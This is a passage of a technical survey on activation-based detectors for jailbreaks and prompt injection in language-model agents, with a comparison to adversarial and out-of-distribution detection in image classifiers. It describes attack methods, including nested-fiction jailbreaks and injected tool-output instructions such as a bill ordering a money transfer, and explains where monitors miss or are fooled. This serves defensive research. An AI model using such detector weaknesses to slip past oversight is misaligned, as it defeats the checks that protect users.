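Sentinel's average accuracy over four datasets was between 90.5% and 93.7%, depending on the model. On another 5,000 jailbreak prompts it reached 91%, against 72% for JBShield and 67% for HiddenDetect, which also read internal activations. But those systems differ from Sentinel in more than the number of layers. Liu and colleagues compare combined layers directly with a single layer in a two-dimensional plot, where the classes overlap less when the layers are combined, and in a test with an attacker who targets the detector. They do not report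 a single-layer version's accuracy on the same datasets, so Geometry-Lite provides better evidence for combining layers.

Sentinel's training data also raises doubt, because the harmful examples are 1,000 captions of sexually explicit images and the harmless ones are 1,000 sentences about the pleasures of home life. On a more varied collection of toxic and neutral text, AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78, and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate ranged from about 5% to 26%. The accuracy of about 84% on that collection is misleading because, for Qwen3-4B, the reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the items are harmful and that Sentinel flagged almost all the harmless ones too.

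The exact choice of layers seems to matter less than the training data. Using the second-best group of layers lowered accuracy only from 93.2% to 90.3%. Lee and colleagues had already combined layers in 2018, in work on out-of-distribution images, and MTK, the nearest-neighbour detector, applies the same idea to jailbreaks.

### Readings taken during the answer

Once the model starts to answer, every new token gives a detector another set of activations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrajGuard* that these activations reveal more than the prompt does, because a jailbreak can disguise its request but the model has to produce the harmful content to comply. In their measurements, the activations for jailbreak prompts often start near those for ordinary prompts and drift towards the harmful region as the answer continues.

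TrajGuard monitors eight layers. At layer $\ell$ and answer token $t$, it computes

$$r_{\ell,t} = d^{\text{benign}}_{\ell,t} - d^{\text{harmful}}_{\ell,t},$$

where the two terms are Mahalanobis distances from reference sets of 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. It averages this difference over a sliding window of the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. The result, $\bar r_t$, feeds a running score:

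$$p_t = 0.8\,p_{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar r_t.$$

If the score stays above its threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses. A language model, by default the one already answering, then reads the prompt and the partial answer and decides whether to stop.

On four undefended models, twelve jailbreak methods had average success rates between 52% and 75%. TrajGuard reduced these to between 2% and 10%. Qwen3Guard, a separate model that classifies prompts, reduced them to between 7% and 9%, so TrajGuard's advantage over a good text filter is modest and disappears on one of the models. TrajGuard added fewer false alarms on XSTest, 1.5 percentage points compared with 12.4 for Qwen3Guard, and delayed each token by only 5.2 milliseconds.

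Waiting for the answer can delay intervention. TrajGuard intervened after an average of 18 to 33 tokens for seven of the twelve methods, but after 86 for DeepInception, which buries the request in nested fiction. By then, a user might have read part of the harmful answer.

Spreading the decision over several tokens reduces false alarms. When a single high score could trigger the judge, the added false alarms rose from 1.5 to 8.9 points. The judge reduces them even more. In a separate test, the activation monitor added 18.4 points without the judge, compared with 1.0 for the full system. Calling the judge every 40 tokens with no activation monitor also added only 1.0 point, though it took about four times as long. Attack success rates are not reported for that test, so it is unknown whether the activations contribute to detection beyond deciding when to call the judge. There is also no comparison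 between eight layers and one.

The prompt and the answer may still provide different evidence. *Beyond the Prompt* examines a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked draft of the answer instead of writing it word by word. One probe reads the prompt and another reads the masked draft before the model fills in any words, and each detects attacks the other misses.

### The cost of more readings

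If each of 30 layers has a 1% false-alarm rate and any one of them can trigger the alarm, 26% of harmless prompts will be flagged, assuming the errors are independent. With 200 tokens instead of 30 layers, the figure is 87%. Errors in real readings are correlated, so the increase should be smaller, but Doda's 100% on XSTest shows that an untrained maximum can perform very badly. The usual solution is to combine the readings into one score and set a single threshold on harmless prompts. An uninformative reading then doesn't automatically add false alarms, though it can still add noise to the score and lower detection.

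Whether another reading improves detection depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the readings already in use. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the formula for two detectors facing the same attacks. If one misses a share $a$ of them and the other a share $b$, the share that gets past both is

$$ab + \rho\, s_a s_b, \qquad s_a = \sqrt{a - a^2}, \quad s_b = \sqrt{b - b^2},$$

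where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20%, both miss 4% when the errors are independent and 12% when the correlation is 0.5. Two neighbouring layers at the same token could easily be more correlated than that, which is a good reason for Sentinel to discard similar layers.

Estimating a combined detector's false-alarm rate from separate tests of its parts can also give too low a figure. The same study tested a stack of seven safeguards, two of them activation probes. Based on the individual results, the stack was expected to refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. The gap may be different for a detector built only from activation readings, since most of these safeguards were of other kinds, but any combined detector needs its own false-alarm test.

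Overfitting is harder to notice when a detector uses more readings, because there are more choices to make. TrajGuard required choosing the number of layers, the window, the smoothing and the number of consecutive alarms. TrajGuard selected the layers using jailbreaks that shared no prompts or templates with the test set, which removes one source of bias.

Sim and Park measured the problem by training on six datasets and testing on the seventh. Geometry-Lite still did better than the best single layer, with an average AUROC of 0.898 against 0.842. The gain was large on WildJailbreak, where it scored 0.990 against 0.835, and tiny on BeaverTails, at 0.763 against 0.754.

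On the three hard datasets, a simpler version that used only the distances from the class averages did better than the full method, which used all three margins. Its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.821, and it caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 29.1%. When the dataset changed, the fitted linear boundaries lost about 70% of their separation between safe and unsafe prompts, while the class averages lost about 5%. On familiar data, the full method did better, with an AUROC of 0.955 compared with 0.883. A developer who tests only on familiar data would therefore pick the version that does worse on these unfamiliar prompts.

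## The view that much of the separation comes from the test data

Sim and Park's linear boundaries lost about 70% of their separation when the dataset changed, as sceptics of activation monitoring would expect. A probe can use any difference between its two training sets. If the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, or more often phrased as commands, a direction that tracks length or phrasing can lower the training error as much as one that tracks harm.

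Testing on held-out prompts from the same collections doesn't reveal the problem, because those prompts contain the same accidental difference. Plotting AUROC against depth doesn't reveal it either. AUROC may rise at the layer where length or topic becomes easy to read, and that rise would look just like the onset of an attack signal.

### Accuracy outside the training collections

Wang and colleagues tested this argument on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on the last token's final-layer activation to distinguish between a collection of harmful prompts and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. They then applied the probes unchanged to three other collections and reported that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points.

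Their detailed results are more lopsided than that range suggests. On Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two unseen sets of harmful prompts, it fell by 56 to 99 points, and one probe caught nothing in HarmBench at all. The probes were therefore calling most unfamiliar prompts harmless, whatever they asked for. Some of this could be a misplaced threshold, since accuracy on a set of purely harmful prompts depends on where the boundary falls as well as on how the prompts rank. But a detector in use has a threshold too, and these would have missed most of the attacks. (*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also tests classifiers on datasets held out whole.)

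A naive Bayes classifier passed the familiar test using only counts of words and short word sequences. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the harmful originals still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded those harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned how harmful requests are phrased. The first result supports this well, but the second is weaker evidence because probes like these tend to classify anything unfamiliar as harmless, which may be why the reworded prompts passed. Rewording the harmful originals in the same way would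 help separate the two explanations.

Single words mattered as well. On XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

A few odd entries in the data can change a result. Among the 1,600 stored examples that the MTK detector uses for Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues found three formatting artefacts, all labelled malicious, that often ranked close to prompts from one suffix attack. Over 50 random draws of the stored examples, the AUROC for that attack rose with the number of artefacts (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing the artefacts with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC. The artefacts contributed little to the low detection rate at 5% false alarms, so they mainly distorted the AUROC, the number most papers report.

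### Position and length in agent conversations

Tests of prompt injection contain different shortcuts. The model in these tests is usually an agent, which carries out a task by calling tools such as an email reader or a web browser. The attacker's text arrives inside a tool's output, so adding an attack also changes the length of the model's input.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a model that operates web pages from screenshots. Their linear probe separated screenshots containing a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, in the same place and style. The probe still separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but it could not separate the malicious banners from the gibberish (0.489). It separated malicious banners from ones with harmless instructions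 with an AUROC of 0.718, so the meaning of the words may have had some effect. The test included only 20 attacked runs and five harmless instructions, too few to estimate the size of that effect.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) extends the question to six text-based open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. It draws on about 23,000 runs per model, collected in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. In the usual evaluation, each example is a moment just before the agent acts. Moments when the agent has just read injected text are labeled as attacks, and the other moments in the same attacked runs are the negatives. The two groups therefore also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just received.

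To test how much those differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that can be computed without access to the model. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes on the models' activations reached 0.97 to 1.00.

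A probe could thus get nearly its whole score without detecting an injection, though that doesn't prove that it does. To check, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with two kinds of harmless cases from the same moment of the same task. A clean twin is that moment in a run with no injection. A harmless look-alike keeps the attack's formatting, including its claim to be an important message from the user, but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. In one example, a bill contains an order to send money to a stranger's account, and the look-alike says that a planning review has moved to Friday. Position and length are much less informative in these comparisons, and the seven-number classifier's score fell to 0.65–0.75 against clean twins and 0.59–0.65 against look-alikes.

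At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. They also flagged 90% of ordinary instructions to a human reader (such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop), which are common in an agent's email.

### Training on matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath then added the twins and look-alikes to the training data as negatives. Training on the twins makes the probe rely less on the moment in the conversation as evidence of an attack, and training on the look-alikes does the same for the formatting. They also added the remaining moments of the clean runs and, as further positives, the attackers' requests without any formatting. Counting repeats, these additions came to roughly 2,000 to 2,500 examples, on top of the existing 17,000 to 24,000.

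Their classifier, a regularised logistic regression, also differed from the standard probe. They therefore trained it on the standard data too, to measure the effect of changing only the classifier. The table gives the median share flagged across the six models.

| Test case | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins, seen applications | 80% | 59% | 17% |
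| Look-alikes, seen applications | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Instructions to people, seen applications | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Unformatted attacks, seen applications | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Clean twins, new applications | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes, new applications | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Instructions to people, new applications | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| Unformatted attacks, new applications | 95% | 89% | 58% |

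In seen applications, the improvement barely reduces detection, and nearly all of the gain on look-alikes comes from the data. If every alarm triggered a slower second check and 1% of tool outputs carried an attack, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million outputs to that check, while the new probe would send 74,000.

Each addition mainly fixed the shortcut it targeted. With the same classifier and layer, adding only twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the classifier still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, with 37% of twins still flagged. Adding an equal number of clean moments from other positions instead of twins cut false alarms on twins only to 45%, so collecting more harmless data is not enough if it doesn't match the attacks.

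The repair was also narrower than the table suggests, because all the training look-alikes used one attack format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices behind a "TODO:" or a fake system-message header, the new probe still flagged 49% of them in seen applications, down from 92% for the same classifier trained on standard data. Those formats had appeared only in attacks in the new probe's training data, so it had no harmless examples of them to learn from.

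Detection results in new applications were mixed. The fall from 95% to 58% on unformatted attacks partly reflects lower scores overall, so it is fairer to compare the probes at the same false alarm rate. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the new probe caught 96% of formatted attacks on Qwen3-8B, while the standard probe caught 78%. On Gemma-4-31B, the new probe caught 82% and the standard probe 30%. The two tied on gpt-oss-20b, the new probe did slightly worse on the two Nemotron models, and both did poorly on Qwen3.5-9B.

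The choice of threshold could reverse the ranking. With a threshold set on the training applications, the new probe flagged 82% of the attacks that the agent obeyed, and the standard probe flagged 80%. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the new application, the standard probe flagged 87% of those attacks and the new probe 74%. Most clean twins score below this strict threshold, while most successful attacks still score above it, so the standard probe's shortcuts remain but do less harm.

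### The part of the signal that survives

Even the standard probes ranked an attack above its clean twin with a median AUROC of 0.87, well below the 0.99 they scored in the usual evaluation but well above chance. For four of the models, Kale and Vishwanath checked how closely the twins match by inserting the injections into the clean runs. In 85% to 89% of cases, the result was identical to the attacked prompt, token for token. Most of the ranking must therefore come from the injected text, so the sceptics' strongest claim, that these probes detect only the setting, is wrong.

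Better training recovered more of the signal. In seen applications, the AUROC against twins rose from 0.87 to 0.92 with the new classifier and to 0.98 with matched negatives. Some of that gain may come from recognizing details, since AgentDojo reuses the same attacker accounts within an application. In new applications, which share none of those accounts, the three figures were 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The matched negatives made false alarms much rarer there but hardly improved the ranking.

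The probe may respond to the injected text without responding to its meaning. Kale and Vishwanath trained a text filter on word counts from the latest tool output, using the same matched data. It separated attacks from their twins with an AUROC of 0.99 in both settings, compared with 0.98 and 0.92 for the probe. The probe was better at ranking unformatted attacks in new applications, scoring 0.85 against the filter's 0.78. With thresholds set on the training applications, the probe also flagged 82% of successful attacks in new ones, while the filter flagged 38%. For attacks with a recognisable format, however, the activations did not improve the ranking.

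*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides better evidence that activations add information beyond a prompt's wording. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts share alarming vocabulary, and tested them on prompt types left out of training. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on four models, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes therefore seem to respond to harmful-sounding wording as well as to harm.

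When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether prompts were harmful, the models did better than the probes, answering 96.5% to 100% correctly, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes therefore didn't fail because the models can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. But asking the question changes what a model computes, so the result doesn't show that the same information is already present at the layer and token a probe reads.

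### Controls for a claim about layers

The usual evaluation may be unable to single out a layer. When Kale and Vishwanath compared layers on held-out training data, most scored near 1.0, so they broke ties by taking the layer closest to the middle. Wang and colleagues' first-layer probes were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, so by that test harmful prompts separate almost immediately. But the same probes caught only 23% to 33% of AdvBench prompts, while probes on the middle and last layers caught 32% to 46%.

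The best layer can also change with the training prompts. Tsatsos repeated the search eight times for Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out a different group of XSTest prompts each time, and the chosen layer ranged from about 40% to 75% of the way through the model. A claim about "the layer where attacks separate" therefore needs repeated runs as well as four controls on the data.

Each attack should be compared at each layer with its clean twin, the same input without the attack. Differences between layers did not appear until Kale and Vishwanath plotted this comparison for new applications. The earliest layers transferred worst overall, and the middle layer was best for three models. For Qwen3.5-9B, however, the best layers were early, and the middle layer's AUROC was 0.08 lower. For a jailbreak, the nearest equivalent to a clean twin is a harmless request inside the same template.

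**Hard negatives** share the attack's format or alarming words, which a twin lacks. They nearly erased TaskTracker's early-layer signal in the smallest model. *What Intermediate Layers Know* reports that its uncertainty signal separates the classes less well when the safe prompts come from JailbreakBench, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. An easy related check is to measure how well a probe separates two harmless collections. The middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* had an AUROC of 0.933 for detecting harm and 0.792 for telling two harmless collections apart, so even a good harm detector carried a good deal of information about which collection a prompt came from.

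The text-only baseline, a word classifier, should be trained and tested on the same prompts as the probe. For agents, the baseline should also include position and length. It should use only information that would be available in practice. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting injections hidden in text using four numbers, but one of them was the change in length from the clean version. That number is zero for every clean example and positive for every attack, so it guaranteed a perfect score.

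Li and colleagues also compared those text injections with harmless insertions of similar length. The AUROC of their probes fell from 0.71 and 0.77 to about 0.36, so the harmless text usually scored higher than the attack. Length can also distort curves over depth. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed parts of an audio attack and found that the resulting activation shift tracked the loss of attack success more closely in deeper layers. A span of random tokens with the same length and position reproduced the overall level of that correlation.

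Some signals remain after controlling for prompt length. *Rift* (2026) padded honest prompts with filler until they were as long as prompts that told a model to lie, and the AUROC of its deception measure stayed at 1.000. The test used 20 facts and one model with 1.5 billion parameters. The filler was a repeated "Note:", which looks nothing like an instruction to play a role, so the result rules out length as the explanation but not wording.

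## Where separation begins in image classifiers

An adversarial image, unlike most out-of-distribution images, has an exact clean counterpart, so researchers can trace the perturbation's effect from layer to layer without confounds such as topic or length. The two kinds of input also seem to separate from normal images at different depths. Adversarial perturbations usually have their largest effect near the output, while some out-of-distribution detectors work best in early layers.

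### The growth of adversarial perturbations

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) saw this growth in divergence across layers when they trained a network to remove adversarial perturbations from images before they reached Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. On their stronger attacks, the network reduced the average pixel difference between the adversarial and clean images from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. It altered clean images by nearly as much, 0.0150, and accuracy on those stayed at 75.3%. The pattern of the remaining pixel changes therefore affected accuracy much more than their size.

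The leftover perturbation caused a small change at the input and a large change in the top layers, measured relative to the size of each layer's clean activation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome*, applied the same measure to GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, using 200 images from each of 100 classes. They tested FGSM, a version of it that takes repeated small steps, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the nearest class boundary. For all three attacks, the distance was small in the shallow layers and grew with depth. A second measure, which compares how a layer's total activity is divided among its filters, grew too. An attack therefore changes which filters respond as well as how strongly. Chen and colleagues attribute the growth to the attack rather than to noise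 in general, because Liao and colleagues had found that the effect of random noise changed little from layer to layer.

A single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs shows why adversarial and random perturbations of the same size might have different effects. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose the unit's weights all have size $w$, with some positive and some negative, and an attacker can change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. If every value changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $3072\,\varepsilon w$. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about $55\,\varepsilon w$. This is a version of an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues. Tanay and Griffin objected that the unit's ordinary activity also grows with the number of inputs, so large sums alone don't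 explain why classifiers are vulnerable. Their objection doesn't affect the difference between aligned and random changes.

The growth looks more abrupt in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (Yoon, Kim and Jang, 2019), which compared clean and attacked versions of 1,000 images in five networks with 19 to 234 layers. The attacks were FGSM and two iterative versions of it. Euclidean distance, divided by the number of values in the layer, stayed small through all the convolutional layers and rose sharply at the last layer, which computes the class scores. Cosine distance rose gradually through the convolutional layers of three networks and went up, down and up again in the other two. At the last layer, it dropped in every network but one.

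Part of the jump in Euclidean distance may come from how the distance was scaled. If the plain distance, rather than its square, was divided by the number of values, narrow layers would look more disturbed than wide ones. For the same typical change per value, a layer of 200 class scores would get a distance 20 times that of a layer with 80,000 values. The averages also include many failed attacks. In three of the five sets of attacked images, every network still classified most images correctly.

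The gradual curves are compatible with the later finding of Yun and colleagues that one or two transitions, usually late in the network, produce most of the amplification. If the disturbance in each image jumps tenfold at a single layer, but the layer varies from image to image, each image has an abrupt curve while the average climbs steadily. Yun and colleagues calculated how concentrated the amplification was in each image, which averaged curves can't show. The exceptions in their data, where the largest ratio came at the first stage, don't contradict the older curves either, because a disturbance can grow by a large ratio and still be small.

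Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, show that the disturbance caused by an adversarial attack is plainly visible by the middle of a ResNet-50. A filter there responds mainly to the object in a clean photograph, but in the attacked version it also responds across irrelevant background. Xie and colleagues found it difficult to measure this noise in a way that allowed comparison between models, because changing a network's design or training changes the scale of all its activations.

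### A detector attached at different depths

A detector can learn to recognise a faint but regular pattern, so the best layer for it may not be the one where clean and perturbed activations are farthest apart. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) tested this by attaching a detector at different depths of a 32-layer ResNet that classified 91.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They kept the ResNet's weights fixed and made an adversarial version of every training image. They then trained the detector, a small convolutional network, to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones using the activations at one position. They tested it on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

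The comparison between positions used the weakest setting of each attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. FGSM and its iterative versions were easiest to detect after the first of the network's three groups of layers, roughly a third of the way through. DeepFool was easiest to detect after the last group, shortly before the class scores. Apart from that last position, DeepFool's detectability varied with depth in the same way as that of the other attacks.

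With the detector at the preferred position for each attack, its accuracy was above 80% for every attack setting that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and above 90% for those that reduced it to below 10%. More damaging attacks were generally easier to detect, though DeepFool was harder to detect than FGSM at a similar level of damage.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that the earlier position works well because the network has extracted some abstract features by that point but still keeps the image's full spatial resolution. Later groups of layers work on a coarser grid, which could blur a fine pattern of pixel changes. DeepFool makes a smaller change and stops once it crosses a class boundary, so it might leave less of a pixel pattern and be easier to recognise by how close the activation lies to the boundary. That would explain the late position, but the experiment didn't test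 it.

The detector has several layers of its own, so it can compute features that the classifier hasn't computed yet. Good detection a third of the way through the classifier therefore doesn't show that the classifier itself has separated clean and perturbed images by then. A linear probe at the same position might do much worse. The detectors also differed slightly in design, with fewer pooling layers at the later positions.

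A detector's failure is equally hard to interpret. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues placed a detector after the fourth pooling layer of a VGG-16 network. It was at least 85% accurate in every setting except the weakest setting of an iterative attack, where it did no better than guessing. A detector trained on a stronger setting of the same attack then recognised the images from that weakest setting with 78% accuracy, so the layer carried a usable signal that the first detector had failed to learn.

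Reading more layers didn't remove the differences between attacks. Chen and colleagues built a detector from visualisations of the features in every convolutional layer and compared it with Metzen and colleagues' single detector on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The Chen detector was more accurate in three of four comparisons on FGSM and its iterative version. On DeepFool it was less accurate on both networks, at 74% and 72%, compared with 82% and 79% for the Metzen detector.

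*Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) attached a separate detector to every intermediate layer and reports that each layer's output helped to distinguish attacked images. Across four attacks, the combined detectors averaged 92.7% accuracy on one dataset and 90.5% on another. Such results suggest that most layers carry some evidence of an ordinary attack. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) completely defeated the detector of Metzen and colleagues with an attack designed against it.

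### An early layer for out-of-distribution images

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) argue that a classifier's last layers are the wrong place to detect out-of-distribution images. Most detectors used to rely on these layers because the classifier's confidence is easiest to measure there. However, the last layers sort normal images into a separate cluster for each class, so a detector has to draw a boundary around every cluster. In an earlier layer, the normal images may still form a single group, with the unfamiliar ones outside it.

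Their algorithm searches for such a layer. At each convolutional layer, it first reduces the activation to one number per filter, the average size of that filter's response over the whole image. It then trains a one-class support vector machine on the classifier's training images. This kind of model learns a boundary around normal data and needs no examples of anything else. Finally, the algorithm tests each layer's boundary on normal images and on one outside dataset. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, and a share $m$ of the outside images passing as well, the detection error is

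$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 + m).$$

The algorithm keeps the layer with the lowest error and discards the rest.

| Classifier | Training data | Selected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with four layers | MNIST (handwritten digits) | second convolutional layer |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | second convolutional layer |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | first pooling layer |
| ResNet-44 | CIFAR-10 | thirteenth residual layer |
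| ResNet-44 | CIFAR-100 | ninth residual layer |

For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Abdelzad and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer with four outside datasets: two of scenes, one of varied objects and one of house numbers. The thirteenth layer was best each time, so although the search needed an outside dataset, in this case it didn't matter which of the four they used. Changing the training data moved the ResNet's best layer from the thirteenth to the ninth. In VGG-16, the best layer shifted only between the second convolutional layer and the first pooling layer, which are adjacent.

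Abdelzad and colleagues call all the selected layers low-level. That fits VGG-16, where the second convolution is near the input, but it is less obvious for the ResNet. A standard ResNet-44 has 21 residual blocks with two convolutions each, so the thirteenth layer is about 30% of the way through if you count convolutions, but about 60% if you count blocks.

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the single-layer detector caught 92% to 98% of images from the four outside datasets, compared with 64% to 79% for the classifier's own confidence. The difference was larger for pure noise. The VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 usually assigned higher confidence to random noise than to real photographs, so its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.12 for Gaussian noise and 0.08 for uniform noise, while the early-layer detector reached 1.000 on both.

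These outside datasets may have been unusually easy for an early layer to separate from CIFAR. Three of the four contain larger photographs reduced to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels, and different resizing methods can leave different fine textures. House numbers also differ from CIFAR's animals and vehicles in colour and composition. Abdelzad and colleagues didn't test a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the outside data, where the classes would have been new but the image format very similar.

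### The best layer with hindsight

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, include that test. They compute an "energy" score from the activations $a_l$ of any layer:

$$E_l(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{a_l^i(x)/T}.$$

The sum runs over all the values in the layer, and the constant $T$ controls how much the largest ones dominate. The formula is an established detector when applied to the class scores. Guglielmo and Masana compare that detector with an oracle that uses the test results to pick the best hidden layer. The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Comparisons are safest within a row, because the study used more than one set of trained networks.

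| What differs from normal images | Class scores | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, similar images | 0.876 | 0.903 |
| New classes, less similar images | 0.912 | 0.960 |
| Brightness | 0.565 | 0.830 |
| Colour saturation | 0.575 | 0.910 |
| Fog | 0.713 | 0.967 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.844 | 0.997 |

Guglielmo and Masana found no single layer that was best for all datasets. The first layers were often good choices for detecting degraded versions of CIFAR-10 images, while the best layers for detecting new classes were on average closer to the end. The stable choice of layer that Abdelzad and colleagues found across four datasets therefore doesn't seem to extend to a wider range of shifts.

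The oracle gives an upper limit, since a deployed detector can't check its answers before choosing a layer. In some hidden layers, unfamiliar images have lower rather than higher energy than normal ones, and the researchers gave the oracle a further advantage by using whichever direction separated the two correctly.

Guglielmo and Masana tested three types of network, including a vision transformer, on four training datasets each. An oracle that picked the best hidden layer, but could not pick the class scores, beat those scores in 10 of 12 comparisons for images less similar to the training data, but in only 6 of 12 for more similar ones. For unfamiliar classes that closely resemble the training data, the output may therefore work as well as any hidden layer.

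Combining the energies of all layers, which avoids having to choose one, didn't work well. The best of three combinations had an average AUROC of 0.851 for similar images and 0.890 for less similar ones, both lower than the class scores achieved alone. Retraining the classifier so that its hidden layers gave different energies to normal and outside images raised the AUROC for less similar images to 0.985, from 0.849 at the output of an ordinary classifier. But accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 78%, and the retrained classifier detected blurred images less well than the ordinary network's best layer did.

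### Selecting several layers

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers across seven families of pretrained vision models. A single intermediate layer rarely beat the final one, and early layers generally did badly. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers gave the largest gains, while including more layers often added noise.

Their method selects the layers without any outside images. It works with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The method calculates the best match at each layer and averages it over a candidate set of layers, which always includes the last. It then computes the entropy of the averaged scores over a collection of unlabelled normal images:

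$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images whose score falls in bin $b$ of a histogram. The set with the lowest entropy, and so the most concentrated scores, wins. This is a rule of thumb. A score that was the same for every image would have the lowest entropy of all and would detect nothing.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% on clearly different images and over 7% on similar ones, relative to earlier methods that need no training. With ImageNet as the normal data and a 5% false-alarm rate, one version of CLIP missed an average of 42% of outside images using only the last layer and 31% using the selected layers. The best competing method missed 33% on average, only slightly more than the selected layers. The selected layers reduced the share of texture images missed from 57% to 26%, but increased the share missed from SUN, a collection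 of scenes, from 37% to 46%. In another version of CLIP, they helped on all four outside datasets.

The best combinations of layers were consistent for a given set of normal images but changed with that set, much like the best single layers Abdelzad and colleagues found. They also depended on the model. Combining layers clearly helped several versions of CLIP but hardly improved transformers trained with ordinary class labels.

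The study may have found poor results for early layers partly because it passed each intermediate activation through the part of the model that normally converts the final activation into class scores or text matches. That part was trained to work with the last layer, so it may miss information that earlier layers hold in another form. Abdelzad and colleagues trained a new detector for each layer, which is a fairer test of early layers. Both studies' results can be correct for their own detectors but provide little evidence about which layer contains the most information.

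### Low-level changes and changes of class

Perturbed images and images of unfamiliar objects should separate from normal ones at different depths, because each layer computes different features. Early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures in small patches of an image. Noise or a change in brightness alters these features directly, often across the whole picture. Later layers have learned to recognise objects despite such changes, so they may suppress the difference a detector needs. In a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, the edges and fur are ordinary and only their combination is new, so the difference should become clearer in the later layers, where the network combines features into objects.

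An adversarial perturbation has a small low-level effect because the attack limits pixel changes, but it chooses those changes so that later layers will turn them into a different class. The paired distances and the late detector position that worked best for DeepFool both fit this account. FGSM, however, shifts nearly every pixel by the same amount, which could leave a regular texture for an earlier detector to find even though the change of class comes later.

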